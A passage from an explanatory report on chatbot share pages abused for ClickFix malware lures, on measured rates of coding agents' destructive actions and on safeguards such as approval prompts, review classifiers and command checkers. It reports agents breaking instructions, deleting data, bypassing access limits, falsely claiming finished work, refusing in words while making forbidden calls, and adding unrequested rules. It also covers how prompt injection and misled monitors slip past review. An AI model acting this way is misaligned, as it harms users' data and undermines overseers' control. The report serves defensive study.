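The two companies also differ on a more important point, whether people could have noticed the trick. Huntress saw "no red flags". Kaspersky points to a line above the Atlas guide that identified it as a copy of a conversation between ChatGPT and "anonymous", and thinks a careful user would have understood at once. I doubt that, because a user could tell from the line that a stranger took part in the conversation, but not that the stranger planned how it would end. The password prompt might not have seemed odd either, because legitimate Terminal commands often need a password.

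### Whose advice it was

OpenAI and xAI hosted these pages, but the attackers shaped their content. Visitors were reading a conversation that the attackers had arranged to end in a harmful command, rather than asking ChatGPT or Grok themselves.

These cases therefore don't show how often a chatbot would give such a command to a user who asked it about disk space. When Kaspersky asked ChatGPT whether to follow the Atlas instructions, it answered that they were not safe. One answer is weak evidence, but it means that ChatGPT's website could display both the command and a warning against it, on different pages.

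The attacks also differ from prompt injection because attackers use the text on the page to fool a person instead of a model. They did not need to break into the AI companies' systems, since publishing a conversation is an ordinary feature.

Visitors can normally tell from a website's address who is responsible for a page, but on a site where anyone can publish, the address identifies only who runs the server. Kaspersky notes that criminals had already exploited this on Dropbox, Google Docs and GitHub. A chatbot's site suits ClickFix especially well because people are used to getting commands from chatbots and checking them by running them.

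### Later campaigns in 2026

In February 2026, researchers at Moonlock Lab found a harmful command in a public Claude artifact, a page or small app that Claude generates and a user can publish. More than 15,000 people had already seen it, according to their post, which the Mac security non-profit Objective-See quoted. A sponsored Google result for common questions about Macs led people to the artifact.

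Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* covers one operation from 8 April to 14 June. The attackers first used Google advertisements for fake download pages on GitLab's free hosting service. On 6 May they started sending people to shared conversations on Claude's website instead, and from 21 May all the traffic Trend Micro observed went there. Some of the conversations posed as guides from Apple Support. The pasted command installed MacSync, another program that steals passwords and wallets.

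Across three campaigns against Mac users, Sophos saw the same shift from fake download sites to shared ChatGPT conversations. Malwarebytes' *Fake Claude search results lure Mac users into ClickFix attack* (2026) described advertisements that showed Claude's real web address and led to shared chats.

Some attacks of this kind use a download link instead of a command. On 29 May, Push Security disclosed a campaign it called LLMShare, in which a shared page on ChatGPT's website showed a fake outage notice and urged visitors to download a desktop app. The download button led to a copy of OpenAI's download page on another site. One clue, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Share Links Abused Through Real OpenAI URLs*, was that the page still had buttons for showing its code and remixing it, which a real service notice would not have. A researcher quoted in Security Boulevard's *Threat Actors Abuse ChatGPT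 Chats to Host Fake Outage Page, Deliver Malware* (2026) thinks such a notice is harder to recognise as an attack than a chat that tells people to use a terminal.

In July, a Claude artifact that imitated the download page for Claude's desktop app affected more than 29 organisations, according to Huntress. People found it through Bing. This attack also used a download rather than a pasted command, so it exploited the same false trust but wasn't ClickFix.

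The September campaign came closest to a chatbot misleading its own user. Visitors used a live chatbot, though the attackers had written its instructions. Palmer (2026), in *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT*, reports that Huntress discovered "Plus 5.6", a custom GPT, which is a version of ChatGPT that follows its builder's instructions. People who searched Google for ChatGPT reached it through sponsored results. It told them that service was limited and linked to a "backup domain", where a fake CAPTCHA page had instructions to paste a command. The command installed a program that could record from the camera and microphone.

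The figures from these campaigns measure different things. Moonlock counted people who saw a page, and Huntress counted organisations in July and at least 40 infections in September. Trend Micro mentions "over 2,000 victims" in its opening, but its detailed figures total 2,530 "traffic hits", about 630 of them to Claude's website. The number of visitors who pasted the command is unknown.

### Removing pages and labelling them

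After Trend Micro reported the shared conversations, Anthropic banned the accounts responsible, disabled the conversations and began work on further measures against abuse. Anthropic's public artifacts also carry a notice that the content is "user-generated and unverified". The fake download page in July deceived people at more than 29 organisations despite carrying this notice. Nobody knows how many other visitors the notice put off, so its effectiveness is unclear.

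Palmer reports that OpenAI had taken down "Plus 5.6" by 25 September, but that Huntress soon found another custom GPT from the same campaign. Removing a page protects later visitors, but the page can do harm in the few days before it is taken down. Removal also does not affect other sites the attackers use. In August, Huntress was still seeing infections from the site behind the July artifact, although the artifact itself was gone.

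Trend Micro asked Anthropic to look for shared conversations that contain terminal commands and receive visitors from paid advertisements. This filter seems sensible because many legitimate conversations contain commands, but few people would pay to advertise them.

Most of these campaigns use advertising. Trend Micro wants Google to check advertisements for shared conversations more strictly, but neither it nor Huntress reports any change by Google. In November 2026, Cato Networks was still finding sponsored results for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that led to harmful commands. ThreatRoundup's *Fake Claude Code and Homebrew Ads Hand Mac Developers a Malware Command* (2026) reports that the advertisements ran under the names of unrelated businesses, including a nutrition company, which suggests that criminals had taken over those businesses' accounts. These advertisements led to fake installation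 pages, so AI companies could not have stopped them by removing content from their own sites.

Browsers can block ClickFix pages that someone has already identified, as Microsoft's Edge does with a service called SmartScreen. Microsoft found more than 250 web addresses in one Mac campaign. The campaign's server checked each visitor's browser, then sent the command to visitors who seemed to have a real Mac and a blank or harmless page to automated scanners. Blocking by address is even harder when the page is on ChatGPT's or Claude's website, because millions of people need the rest of the site.

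### Paste warnings

Apple responded with a Terminal warning in macOS 26.4, released in March 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026). When someone pastes a suspicious command into Terminal, whichever website it came from, an alert appears with the heading "Possible malware, Paste blocked". It explains that scammers often spread such instructions through websites, chat agents and phone calls.

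According to Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script*, the paste alert appears only for people who don't regularly use Terminal and who copied the command from somewhere like a website, a chat agent or an email. The user can still click "Paste Anyway". A second alert blocks commands and scripts that contain malware known to Apple.

Wardle (2026), in *No Paste for You!*, analyzed the feature and found that macOS sends its malware scanner the text being pasted, the app it came from and the app it is going to. Apple doesn't let other companies' security tools receive this information, and Wardle objects to that. Wardle's own free tool, which had started checking pastes a month earlier, has to watch for the paste keystroke instead, and Wardle admits this is not ideal.

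Showing the warning only to infrequent Terminal users spares programmers constant interruptions, but it also leaves some targets without a warning. Lures for AI developer tools accounted for 82.8% of the traffic in the campaign Trend Micro described, and many people who want those tools probably use Terminal every week. Moonlock's *Apple adds a ClickFix warning to macOS Terminal* reported that early reviewers had trouble triggering the alert, which the limit may also explain.

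Apple has not published how often people see the alert or how many then paste anyway, and the outside evidence is indirect. On 8 April, about two weeks after the release, *ClickFix technique uses Script Editor instead of Terminal on macOS* (Xhaflaire, 2026) described a fake Apple page that avoided Terminal by opening a ready-made script in Script Editor, another app that comes with every Mac. Xhaflaire sees this as attackers adapting to the new alert, which would mean they considered it an obstacle. However, criminals had used Script Editor before, so the timing may be a coincidence. On macOS 26.4, Script Editor showed its own warning before the user could run the script.

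Other attackers continued to use Terminal. The campaign Trend Micro reported used it until June, and Microsoft described another in August. Either enough people still had older versions of macOS, or the paste alert did not appear for them, or they clicked past it. Trend Micro overstates the problem when it claims that shared chats leave defenders with no automated control and only the user's vigilance. The paste alert works regardless of the website's reputation, though nobody has shown how much protection it gives.

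Huntress and Microsoft both advise people that no genuine CAPTCHA requires a pasted command. That rule doesn't cover installation guides. The real instructions for Homebrew, a popular program for installing software on Macs, also begin with a command to paste, and the criminals in Cato's report imitated them. For software, Trend Micro advises going directly to the maker's website instead of clicking an advertisement, which would have protected someone looking for Atlas or Claude Code.

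Kaspersky suggests asking a chatbot what an unfamiliar command does before running it. A chatbot can recognise a command that downloads a program from an unknown server and runs it, but it can't determine what that server will send.

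## How often generated code causes harm

Code from an AI agent can do serious harm, such as wiping a database or stealing passwords. To estimate how often it causes harm, researchers have counted the failures that users report, tested agents on tasks that contain a hazard, and sorted public records of security incidents. The resulting numbers are large, but none of them is the probability that an agent will do damage in an ordinary session.

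### Failures that users reported

Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 GitHub issues (public posts where users report bugs or request changes) from the project pages of 13 AI models and coding tools, including Claude Code and Meta's Code Llama. They left out six agent frameworks because most complaints there concerned interface bugs and similar problems, not the model.

Three open-weight language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, and 789 issues remained. The first author and two annotators then read those issues. They rejected setup mistakes, feature requests and ordinary bugs with no wider effect, and confirmed 547 failures. All 547 arose in normal work, without an attacker.

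The first author drew on 185 research papers and labelled 118 issues to build a set of categories. The two annotators practised on 100 issues, then independently labelled test sets of 30 and 39 issues. Their agreement with the first author's labels was 0.93 and 1.00 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. These scores show that the three people used the labels consistently, but the users' accounts could still be inaccurate, and many issues omit the prompt that came before the failure.

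| What the agent did | Issues | Share of the 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction (constraint violation) | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destroyed data, code or system files (destructive operation) | 134 | 24.5% |
| Got around an access limit (authorization bypass) | 100 | 18.3% |
| Claimed work it had not done ("deception") | 86 | 15.7% |
| Exposed passwords or other secrets | 44 | 8.0% |
| Wrote or ran insecure code | 41 | 7.5% |

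One issue can have several labels, so the rows overlap. "Deception" refers only to the false claim, not to the model's intent. Package hallucination, which six of the research papers examined, appeared in just one issue. Users may not report an install command that simply fails.

The researchers rated 326 of the 547 failures as high or critical. "Critical" meant immediate, irreversible harm, and "high" meant serious harm that would take a lot of manual work to repair. Users lost data in 170 cases and suffered a security breach in 101. In one case, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code in an eight-hour session and replaced them with 555 lines that didn't work.

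Some harm was financial and involved no deletion. Another agent set up a cloud database that cost $375 a month to hold 35 megabytes of data. The developer noticed six months later, when the bill had reached $2,400.

More than 65% of the failures occurred while agents were fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software. Agents performed 77 destructive operations while fixing bugs and 65 during setup. Those figures add up to more than 134, so some issues presumably count under both tasks. There were 46 failures of all kinds while agents were writing documentation, and 18 while they were optimising code.

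The causes are less certain than the counts, because public issues rarely include a full record of what the agent did. The cause Al Hasan and Biswas identify most often, in 244 issues, is that the model prioritized the main task over the user's restrictions. They rely partly on agents' own explanations, which are unreliable. They also examined 15 issues more closely and traced nine to the model and six to the software around it. That sample is too small to show how often each is at fault, and the study had already excluded agent frameworks, which removed many complaints about software.

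### Why these counts are not rates

The confirmed failures make up 3.3% of the GitHub issues, but that percentage doesn't measure the share of agent sessions that go wrong. To calculate that share, the researchers would need the total number of sessions, including those nobody wrote about. The 134 destructive operations would be one per 1,000 sessions if users had run 134,000 sessions, and one per million if they had run 134 million.

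People are also more likely to report a disaster than a file they restored in a minute, so the share of all failures that were high or critical is probably lower than the 60% among reported failures. The count of failures is certainly too low, because companies often deal with accidents privately, some users never notice the damage, and the researchers' filter tended to drop poorly documented cases.

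The figures for tasks have the same weakness. If every task were equally dangerous and half of all sessions were bug fixes, about half of the failures would still occur during bug fixing. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they can't estimate the chance of failure for any task. But elsewhere they conclude that letting an agent change a codebase makes a serious failure much more likely. That is plausible, since an agent needs write access to delete files, but the issues don't measure how much more likely.

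The counts also don't show whether agents are becoming safer. The number of failure labels rose from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July, then stayed between 99 and 182 a month. Growing use could produce this pattern even if each session became less risky. Most reports concern a few popular tools, such as Claude Code, because more people use them. The data end in January 2026, before the release of today's models.

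### Tests with a hazard in every task

A benchmark has a set number of tasks, so researchers can calculate a failure rate. An early example is *RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which uses 4,050 prompts to test whether an agent will run risky code. The prompts contain Python programs, shell scripts or descriptions in ordinary language. The agent works in a container, and a script checks what happened. Another 160 prompts test whether the agent will write malware.

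*RedCode* gives the agent a dangerous task and tests whether the agent carries it out. This tests refusal well, but the agents that deleted databases and home directories chose the dangerous command themselves. Later benchmarks resemble those accidents more closely because they give agents ordinary tasks in which something can go wrong.

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 tasks. Each task starts in a new container holding a small software project with its code, settings and Git history. The user's request is reasonable, but each task contains one of three hazards. In 289 tasks, an attacker has hidden a malicious instruction in a file or a tool's output. In 186, there is no attacker, but the agent can choose between a safe method and a risky one, such as changing part of a database or resetting all of it. In the other 241, a note or setting in the project shows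 that the requested action would be unsafe there.

Hu and colleagues describe the benchmark as judging the final state of the project, but its scoring rules also cover the commands run along the way. Software marks a run as harmful if it leaves destructive file changes, leaks data, breaks another general safety rule, or includes a command that matches a pattern listed as harmful for that task. A language model then checks for harm that these rules miss, such as steps that are harmless individually but do damage together. It can add a violation but can't remove one, so a run can count as harmful because of a command that left no lasting damage.

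| Model | All tasks | Hidden instruction | Agent's own choice | Warning in the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.7% | 43.7% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 64.0% | 60.6% | 66.5% |
| GLM-5 | 71.0% | 63.7% | 66.3% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7% | 84.3% | 75.9% | 91.9% |

The table shows the share of harmful runs for four of the models, including the best and the worst. The percentages leave out runs in which an agent did no harm but failed the task or refused it needlessly, so that these failures don't make a model look safer. Including them lowers the harmful share to about 47% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 53% for GPT-5.4.

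Across all 13 models, 68.3% of runs were harmful when there was no attacker, compared with 70.1% when there were hidden instructions. A filter that caught every malicious instruction would therefore leave most of the problem. The share of harmful runs was highest, at 82.5%, when the warning was in the project itself, so a note saying "production, do not reset" is not a reliable safeguard.

The two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each complied no more than 1.1% of the time on two older benchmarks of openly harmful requests. But a model that refuses to write a virus can still choose an overly broad delete command when asked to free disk space.

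Those two models also recognised a danger too late more often than the others. In 9.0% of Claude Opus 4.6's harmful runs and 7.4% of GPT-5.4's, the agent stopped only after doing harm. In Hu and colleagues' results, both models had more failed or needlessly refused runs than most of the others. This contradicts the researchers' suggestion that the two models recognised dangers late more often because they failed fewer tasks and so encountered more hazards.

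The agent software made little difference to the share of harmful runs. On a sample of 100 tasks, the average ranged from 67.8% to 70.5% across the three programs used to run the models. None of the three was a commercial product such as Claude Code, and the test software carried out the agent's commands without asking a person first. An approval prompt might have prevented some of the harm.

Every task behind these percentages contained a hazard, and most everyday tasks presumably don't, so the percentages are not rates for everyday work. They also depend on what counts as harm. Kaya and colleagues, who counted only permanent loss of protected data, found a much lower share on their hazardous tasks, although their models were much weaker. Hu and colleagues' results are strong evidence that the models they tested handled hazards badly, but weaker evidence about current agents, because Anthropic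 and OpenAI have both released several stronger models since.

### OWASP's incident records

OWASP (2026) used incident records for the first time for its 2026 list of risks in LLM applications. OWASP's Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for automatic classifiers to assign a category.

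The records counted for a quarter of each ranking and a vote by security practitioners counted for the rest, because the project's leaders didn't want one unusual year of data to override the judgment of hundreds of people. The final order therefore mostly reflects what practitioners worry about.

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. A system has excessive agency when its model has more functions, permissions or freedom than it needs, so that a bad output can lead to a damaging action. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says the vote and the records match most clearly on this risk. Excessive agency also fits the GitHub issues, where many agents deleted things or got around access limits.

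Improper output handling, the failure to check a model's output before passing it to another program, fell from fifth place to tenth. Advait Patel, who created an OWASP security tool called DockSec, told ReversingLabs that this was "a relative move on a crowded list". He thinks it fell because the other risks became more urgent, and that output handling did not become safer. Invicti gives the same explanation.

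This explains only part of the fall. Excessive agency, misinformation and unbounded consumption (uncontrolled use of computing resources) all rose from below improper output handling to above it, which alone would have pushed it down to eighth. It fell to tenth because hidden context exposure and weaknesses in the databases that models search also overtook it. Those two categories each dropped one place themselves, so something must also have lowered output handling relative to them.

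Developers may have become better at handling output, since the main remedies, such as escaping HTML, are old and well understood. OWASP makes a similar argument about prompt injection, which would have missed the top ten if only incident records had counted. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP thinks the low count reflects how hard security teams work against it. A low count could also mean that attackers seldom try or that victims seldom find out.

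The way OWASP sorts incidents may also have contributed. When an agent runs a harmful command, OWASP could classify the fault as unchecked output or as too much freedom, and the choice affects both rankings. OWASP now has a separate list for agents, so practitioners may also have started to see harmful code as an agent problem. Neither explanation would mean that web applications had become safer.

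A ranking gives only the order of the categories, so it can't show which of these explanations is right. Output handling could have caused more incidents than before and still fallen in the ranking. A shop that displays a chatbot's answers on its website needs to escape them as much as it did in 2025.

Practitioners voted misinformation, which includes unintentional errors in code, near the bottom of their ranking, but it ranked near the top in the incident records. This suggests that security teams underestimate such errors compared with attacks. Hu and colleagues also found a high share of harmful runs without any attacker, which is consistent with this interpretation.

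OWASP's records are no better than GitHub issues for calculating how often generated code causes harm. Vulnerability databases list flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them, and a flaw in a product used by thousands of companies may count only once. The AI Incident Database depends on submissions from experts and the public, so MIT's *incident timeline*, which uses a language model to sort those reports, doesn't show how often AI systems fail.

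### How rare errors add up

Even a very low error rate can make an accident likely if an agent runs enough commands. Suppose an agent makes one destructive error per 10,000 commands on average, a rate invented for this example.

The chance that one command causes no destructive error is then 0.9999. If the commands are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances for the next, the chance of getting through 5,000 of them safely is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 5,000 times, or about 0.61. The chance of at least one error is the remainder:

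```text
1 − 0.9999^5000 ≈ 0.39
```

| Commands | Chance of at least one destructive error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 5,000 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99% |

A developer whose agent runs 50 commands a day reaches 5,000 commands in 100 days. A company with 100 such developers reaches 5,000 in one day, so each day it could face a 39% chance of a destructive error, even if most of its developers have never seen one.

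Real commands are not independent, because an agent that has mistaken production for staging will probably run several harmful commands in a row. In the trials by Kaya and colleagues, repeats of a task nearly always ended the same way. If the hypothetical agent's errors always came in groups of five, the chance of any error in 5,000 commands would fall from 39% to about 10%, but each accident would involve five errors.

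Agents used by different developers can also fail at the same time. If 100 developers at a company use the same model, a bad update or a malicious web page could affect many of them on the same day. The company might have no accidents for months and then a dozen at once, whereas independent errors would be spread out more evenly.

The average rate may also be wrong for a particular user. Most shell commands only read files or run tests, while a command that clears disk space is much more likely to delete the wrong thing. If an agent did only clean-up work, with an error rate of one in 1,000, it would have a more than 99% chance of making at least one error in 5,000 independent commands.

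Backups can prevent some destructive errors from causing permanent loss. If they could reverse nine out of ten errors in the original example, the chance of at least one permanent loss in 5,000 commands would be about 5%. Cutting the agent's error rate to one per 100,000 commands would reduce that chance equally, but a company can arrange backups without waiting for a better model.

### Measuring the rate for current models

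Rare errors are hard to measure. To be 95% confident that an agent makes fewer than one destructive error per 10,000 commands, a tester would need to see about 30,000 independent commands without such an error. A benchmark of 716 ordinary tasks with ten commands each would have only 7,160 commands, and an agent that averages one destructive error per 10,000 commands would have about a 49% chance of finishing it without making one.

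Benchmark designers learn more from each task by adding hazards, but the result then depends on which hazards they choose. Converting it into a rate for ordinary work would also require measuring how often real users' projects contain similar hazards, which Hu and colleagues did not do.

Model providers are in a better position to measure the rate, because their servers generate the agents' tool calls. They could publish it in a system card, the report on a new model's abilities and safety tests that its developer issues with it. A useful figure would include the number of destructive errors, the total number of commands or sessions, and whether they came from real use or from tests designed to provoke mistakes.

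The company would also have to separate mistakes from deletions that users wanted, which isn't always possible from the command alone. `DELETE FROM orders` is correct if the shop owner asked to empty the table. The company could check a sample of commands against the users' requests, but it might not know whether a backup later restored the data, so a count of harmful commands wouldn't show how many people permanently lost data.

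## Instructions, approvals, command checks and sandboxes

A coding agent's command can meet several safeguards before it does any harm. Written instructions and the model's training affect whether the agent proposes the command at all. A person or a program may then approve or block it, and a sandbox limits what it can reach once it runs. Suppose a developer at the shop has finished a new version of the website, and the agent proposes this command:

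```bash
rsync -avz ./build/ admin@gpu01:/data/
```

The command copies the folder `build` to another computer, `gpu01`, using the account `admin` there. Developers do this every day, but the same program could also send private files to a stranger's computer.

### Written rules

Many coding agents read an instruction file in the project folder, such as `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code or `AGENTS.md` for Codex. A developer might include a rule such as "never copy files to another computer without asking". The model receives this rule as text, and nothing outside the model enforces it.

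Claude Code also has permission settings that its software enforces. A deny rule blocks every command that matches a pattern, and an ask rule makes the software check with the user first. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) measured how many written rules have such a control. A language model found 870 security rules in 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files, and two security practitioners checked a sample. Built-in controls fully covered only 4.4% of the rules, or 16.6% on the loosest reading.

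A deny rule can easily enforce "Never run npm publish" because it can recognise the command. "Never commit secrets" is harder to enforce because permission patterns check commands and file paths, not file contents. A setting also can't enforce a rule that allows a command only when the team is releasing a new version, because it can't detect a release. These rules all look alike in the file, so a developer may think a rule is enforced when it isn't. The figures don't show how many rules are unenforced, because Yan's method missed about a third of the security rules in the files and some teams may enforce rules with their own scripts.

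*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a rules file with a gate, which is a filter that blocks a fixed list of requests. Three coding agents worked on small projects that offered forbidden shortcuts, such as an old route to a service with a note saying not to use it. With the gate in place, agents tried something forbidden in 5 of 90 runs (three without the rules file and two with it), and the gate blocked every attempt.

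Five attempts are too few to show whether the file helped. An error in Dhuri's script also meant that the agents with the rules file never tried these shortcuts without the gate in place. The study is good evidence for using a gate when someone can list the forbidden requests in advance, but it does not show how much a rules file achieves alone.

The file also lowered Codex's score on Dhuri's hidden tests, from 99.0% to 67.7%. One rule required payment calls and similar requests to carry a key that stops the same request from taking effect twice, and Codex added this requirement where it wasn't part of the task. Codex's reading was defensible, because another rule was to choose the strictest interpretation of anything unclear. The scores of the other three agents in this part of the study changed by less than 2.5 points.

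### Refusing in words and in actions

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests. Tests of this training usually examine what the model writes, but an agent can write a refusal and still take the action. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools for work in six fields, such as medicine and finance. They asked the models for things the rules forbade, such as patients' records, and varied the instructions that came with the tools. The table shows the share of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden tool call.

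| Model | Neutral instructions | Told to check authorisation | Told to use tools freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

Adding a few cautious sentences to the instructions improved every model's results by 15 to 42 percentage points, so instructions change what agents attempt. Claude led mostly because it used no tools in 74% of the neutral runs. When they did use a tool, the six models avoided the forbidden calls in only 11% to 24% of runs. Excluding runs without tool use is a little unfair to Claude, since using no tool is often the right response to a forbidden request.

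Even with the cautious instructions, a model made a forbidden call but refused in its final message in 219 runs, about 5% of the total. With the instructions to use tools freely, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 refusals came with a forbidden call. The final message comes after the tool calls, so some of these models may have fetched the data and then declined to share it. Withholding the data still protects it to some extent, but a refusal after a delete command comes too late to prevent the deletion.

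Cartagena and Teixeira also ran the requests with software that blocked forbidden calls. Unlike the cautious instructions, the software did not measurably reduce how often the models attempted these calls, although the test could have missed a drop of less than about ten percentage points. With neutral instructions, it did reduce how often private data appeared in the final answers, by 6 to 31 percentage points.

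Ge, Sun and colleagues reported similar results in *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (July 2026). They asked coding agents in a container to perform unsafe operations from the RedCode benchmark, first directly, then by presenting the same operations in ways that made the danger less obvious. They judged the outcome by the commands that ran and the files that changed, not by what the agents wrote.

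Across twelve combinations of a model and open-source agent software, the share of unsafe operations carried out rose from 44% to 74% when the request contained code, and from 28% to 54% when it described the operation in words. Ge and colleagues describe 44% and 28% as refusal rates, but in their results table these are the average shares of direct requests that the agents carried out. The average refusal rates in the table are about 34% for requests with code and 52% for requests in words.

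Commercial products also carried out most of the requests. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 performed 70% of the unsafe operations when asked directly with code and 92% after the presentation changed. For Codex with GPT-5.1, the figures were 80% and 97%. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may refuse more often. The results are still a good reason to test an agent by what it does, because some agents accepted an unsafe request but failed to complete it.

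### What a person can judge from a prompt

If the agent proposes a command anyway, an approval prompt can show it to the user before it runs. From the `rsync` command, the user can see which folder it copies, to which computer and under which account. The command doesn't show whether `build` contains customer records, whether the live website uses `/data/`, or whether the copy will overwrite newer files there. A user who knows both computers may be able to answer these questions. When a command starts a script, the prompt may show only the script's name.

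Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the tool's permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, and a user who read every prompt carefully would approve most of them too, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless.

In an experiment that Anthropic paid for, a research company had 1,053 professional testers work on a coding task with an agent. At one point in each session, the approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

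Developers may be more careful on their own computers than the testers, who had no files of their own at risk. The decline during a session looks like fatigue, though the testers who clicked fastest may also have seen the most prompts. Even allowing for both, a safeguard that nearly nine in ten people click through is weak protection against a rare mistake.

Approval prompts also annoy people enough that many turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some time bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI had given advance approval to every command beginning with `python`, which allows an agent to run programs that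 nobody has read.

### Models that review commands

Anthropic and OpenAI now let a second model answer many of these approval prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic made its version, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model, called a classifier, that reviews some of the agent's actions. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier unless the user has already allowed them with a narrow rule. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might make a bad action sound reasonable, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain planted instructions.

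A quick check errs on the side of blocking, and anything it flags gets a slower review. Anthropic measured the quick check alone and the two steps together:

| Test | Quick check alone | With the slower review |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real cases where the agent exceeded its task | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

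The slower review removes most of the false alarms but also misses more of the dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not approved overwriting the project's shared history.

The classifier blocked 89% of the commands that fooled most of the paid testers. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because the sessions were not a random sample and people who approve commands by hand may be doing riskier work.

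Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09% against the same models without auto mode, so the test could hardly show what auto mode adds. OpenAI's reviewer had a clearer effect, cutting the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI released a newer version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

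OpenAI's reviewer, Auto-review, has the narrower job of judging only Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox and asked to go outside for the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 requests and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

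In OpenAI's tests with invented cases, Auto-review denied 90.3% of actions that went too far and 99.3% of those prompted by several kinds of injection. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers found ways to mislead it and that such a system can't give firm guarantees. Auto-review also never reviews what the agent does inside the sandbox.

Claude Code and Codex both limit how long an agent can keep trying after a denial. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex must find a "materially safer path" or stop and ask the user. Codex also halts a run after repeated denials.

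### CARE, a check for shell commands

A reviewing model takes time, costs money and may judge the same command differently on different days. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that decides most cases with fixed rules. The checker rewrites each command into a standard form without running it, then gives it four risk scores between 0 and 1. A weighted sum of the scores determines what happens next.

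For the `rsync` command at the start of this section, which is one of their own examples, the scores are as follows:

| What CARE examines | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of command | 0.40, for a network transfer | 0.3 |
| The files and folders it names | 0, because none is sensitive | 0.3 |
| Known risky patterns | 0.75, for a copy to another computer | 0.3 |
| The structure of the command | 0, because it is simple | 0.1 |

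```text
0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.345
```

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and blocks one that scores 0.35 or more. For scores in between, it blocks the command if it finds strong evidence in a single category, such as a write to a protected system folder. This command scores just under 0.35, and no category has strong evidence, so CARE sends the command and the evidence to a language model. The model classifies the command as safe, and `rsync` copies 42 files in 3.8 seconds.

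CARE does not receive the user's instructions, so it would have allowed the same command even if the developer had told the agent to build the website but not to publish it. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages, so it at least has the information needed to distinguish the two cases.

#### Detection and false alarms

Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 220 dangerous commands and 329 safe ones. It blocked 75.91% of the dangerous commands and three (0.91%) of the safe ones. Without the language model, it blocked the same dangerous commands and six safe ones. The three extra safe commands it blocked were all `rsync` transfers between computers.

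CARE added an average of 2.32 milliseconds per command, or 0.34 without the language model, both too short to notice. It used the model for only 23 of the 549 commands, and for those the delay could exceed 50 milliseconds. The model ran on a server with four powerful graphics processors, so it would probably be slower on a laptop.

When dangerous commands are rare, even a check with a low false-alarm rate can block more harmless commands than dangerous ones. Liu and colleagues consider 10,000 commands, of which 100 are dangerous. CARE would stop 76 of the dangerous commands, miss 24 and block about 90 harmless ones, so more than half of its blocks would be mistakes. If only one command in 10,000 were dangerous, CARE would block about 91 harmless commands and have roughly a three-in-four chance of stopping the dangerous one.

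Blocking a harmless command needn't stop the work, because an agent can often try another way. An agent allowed up to five turns completed 65.33% of 300 ordinary tasks both with and without CARE. But in later tests CARE blocked 8% to 13% of safe commands, some of which Liu and colleagues chose because they look dangerous. A developer who changes permissions or deletes temporary files every day might see rates closer to these.

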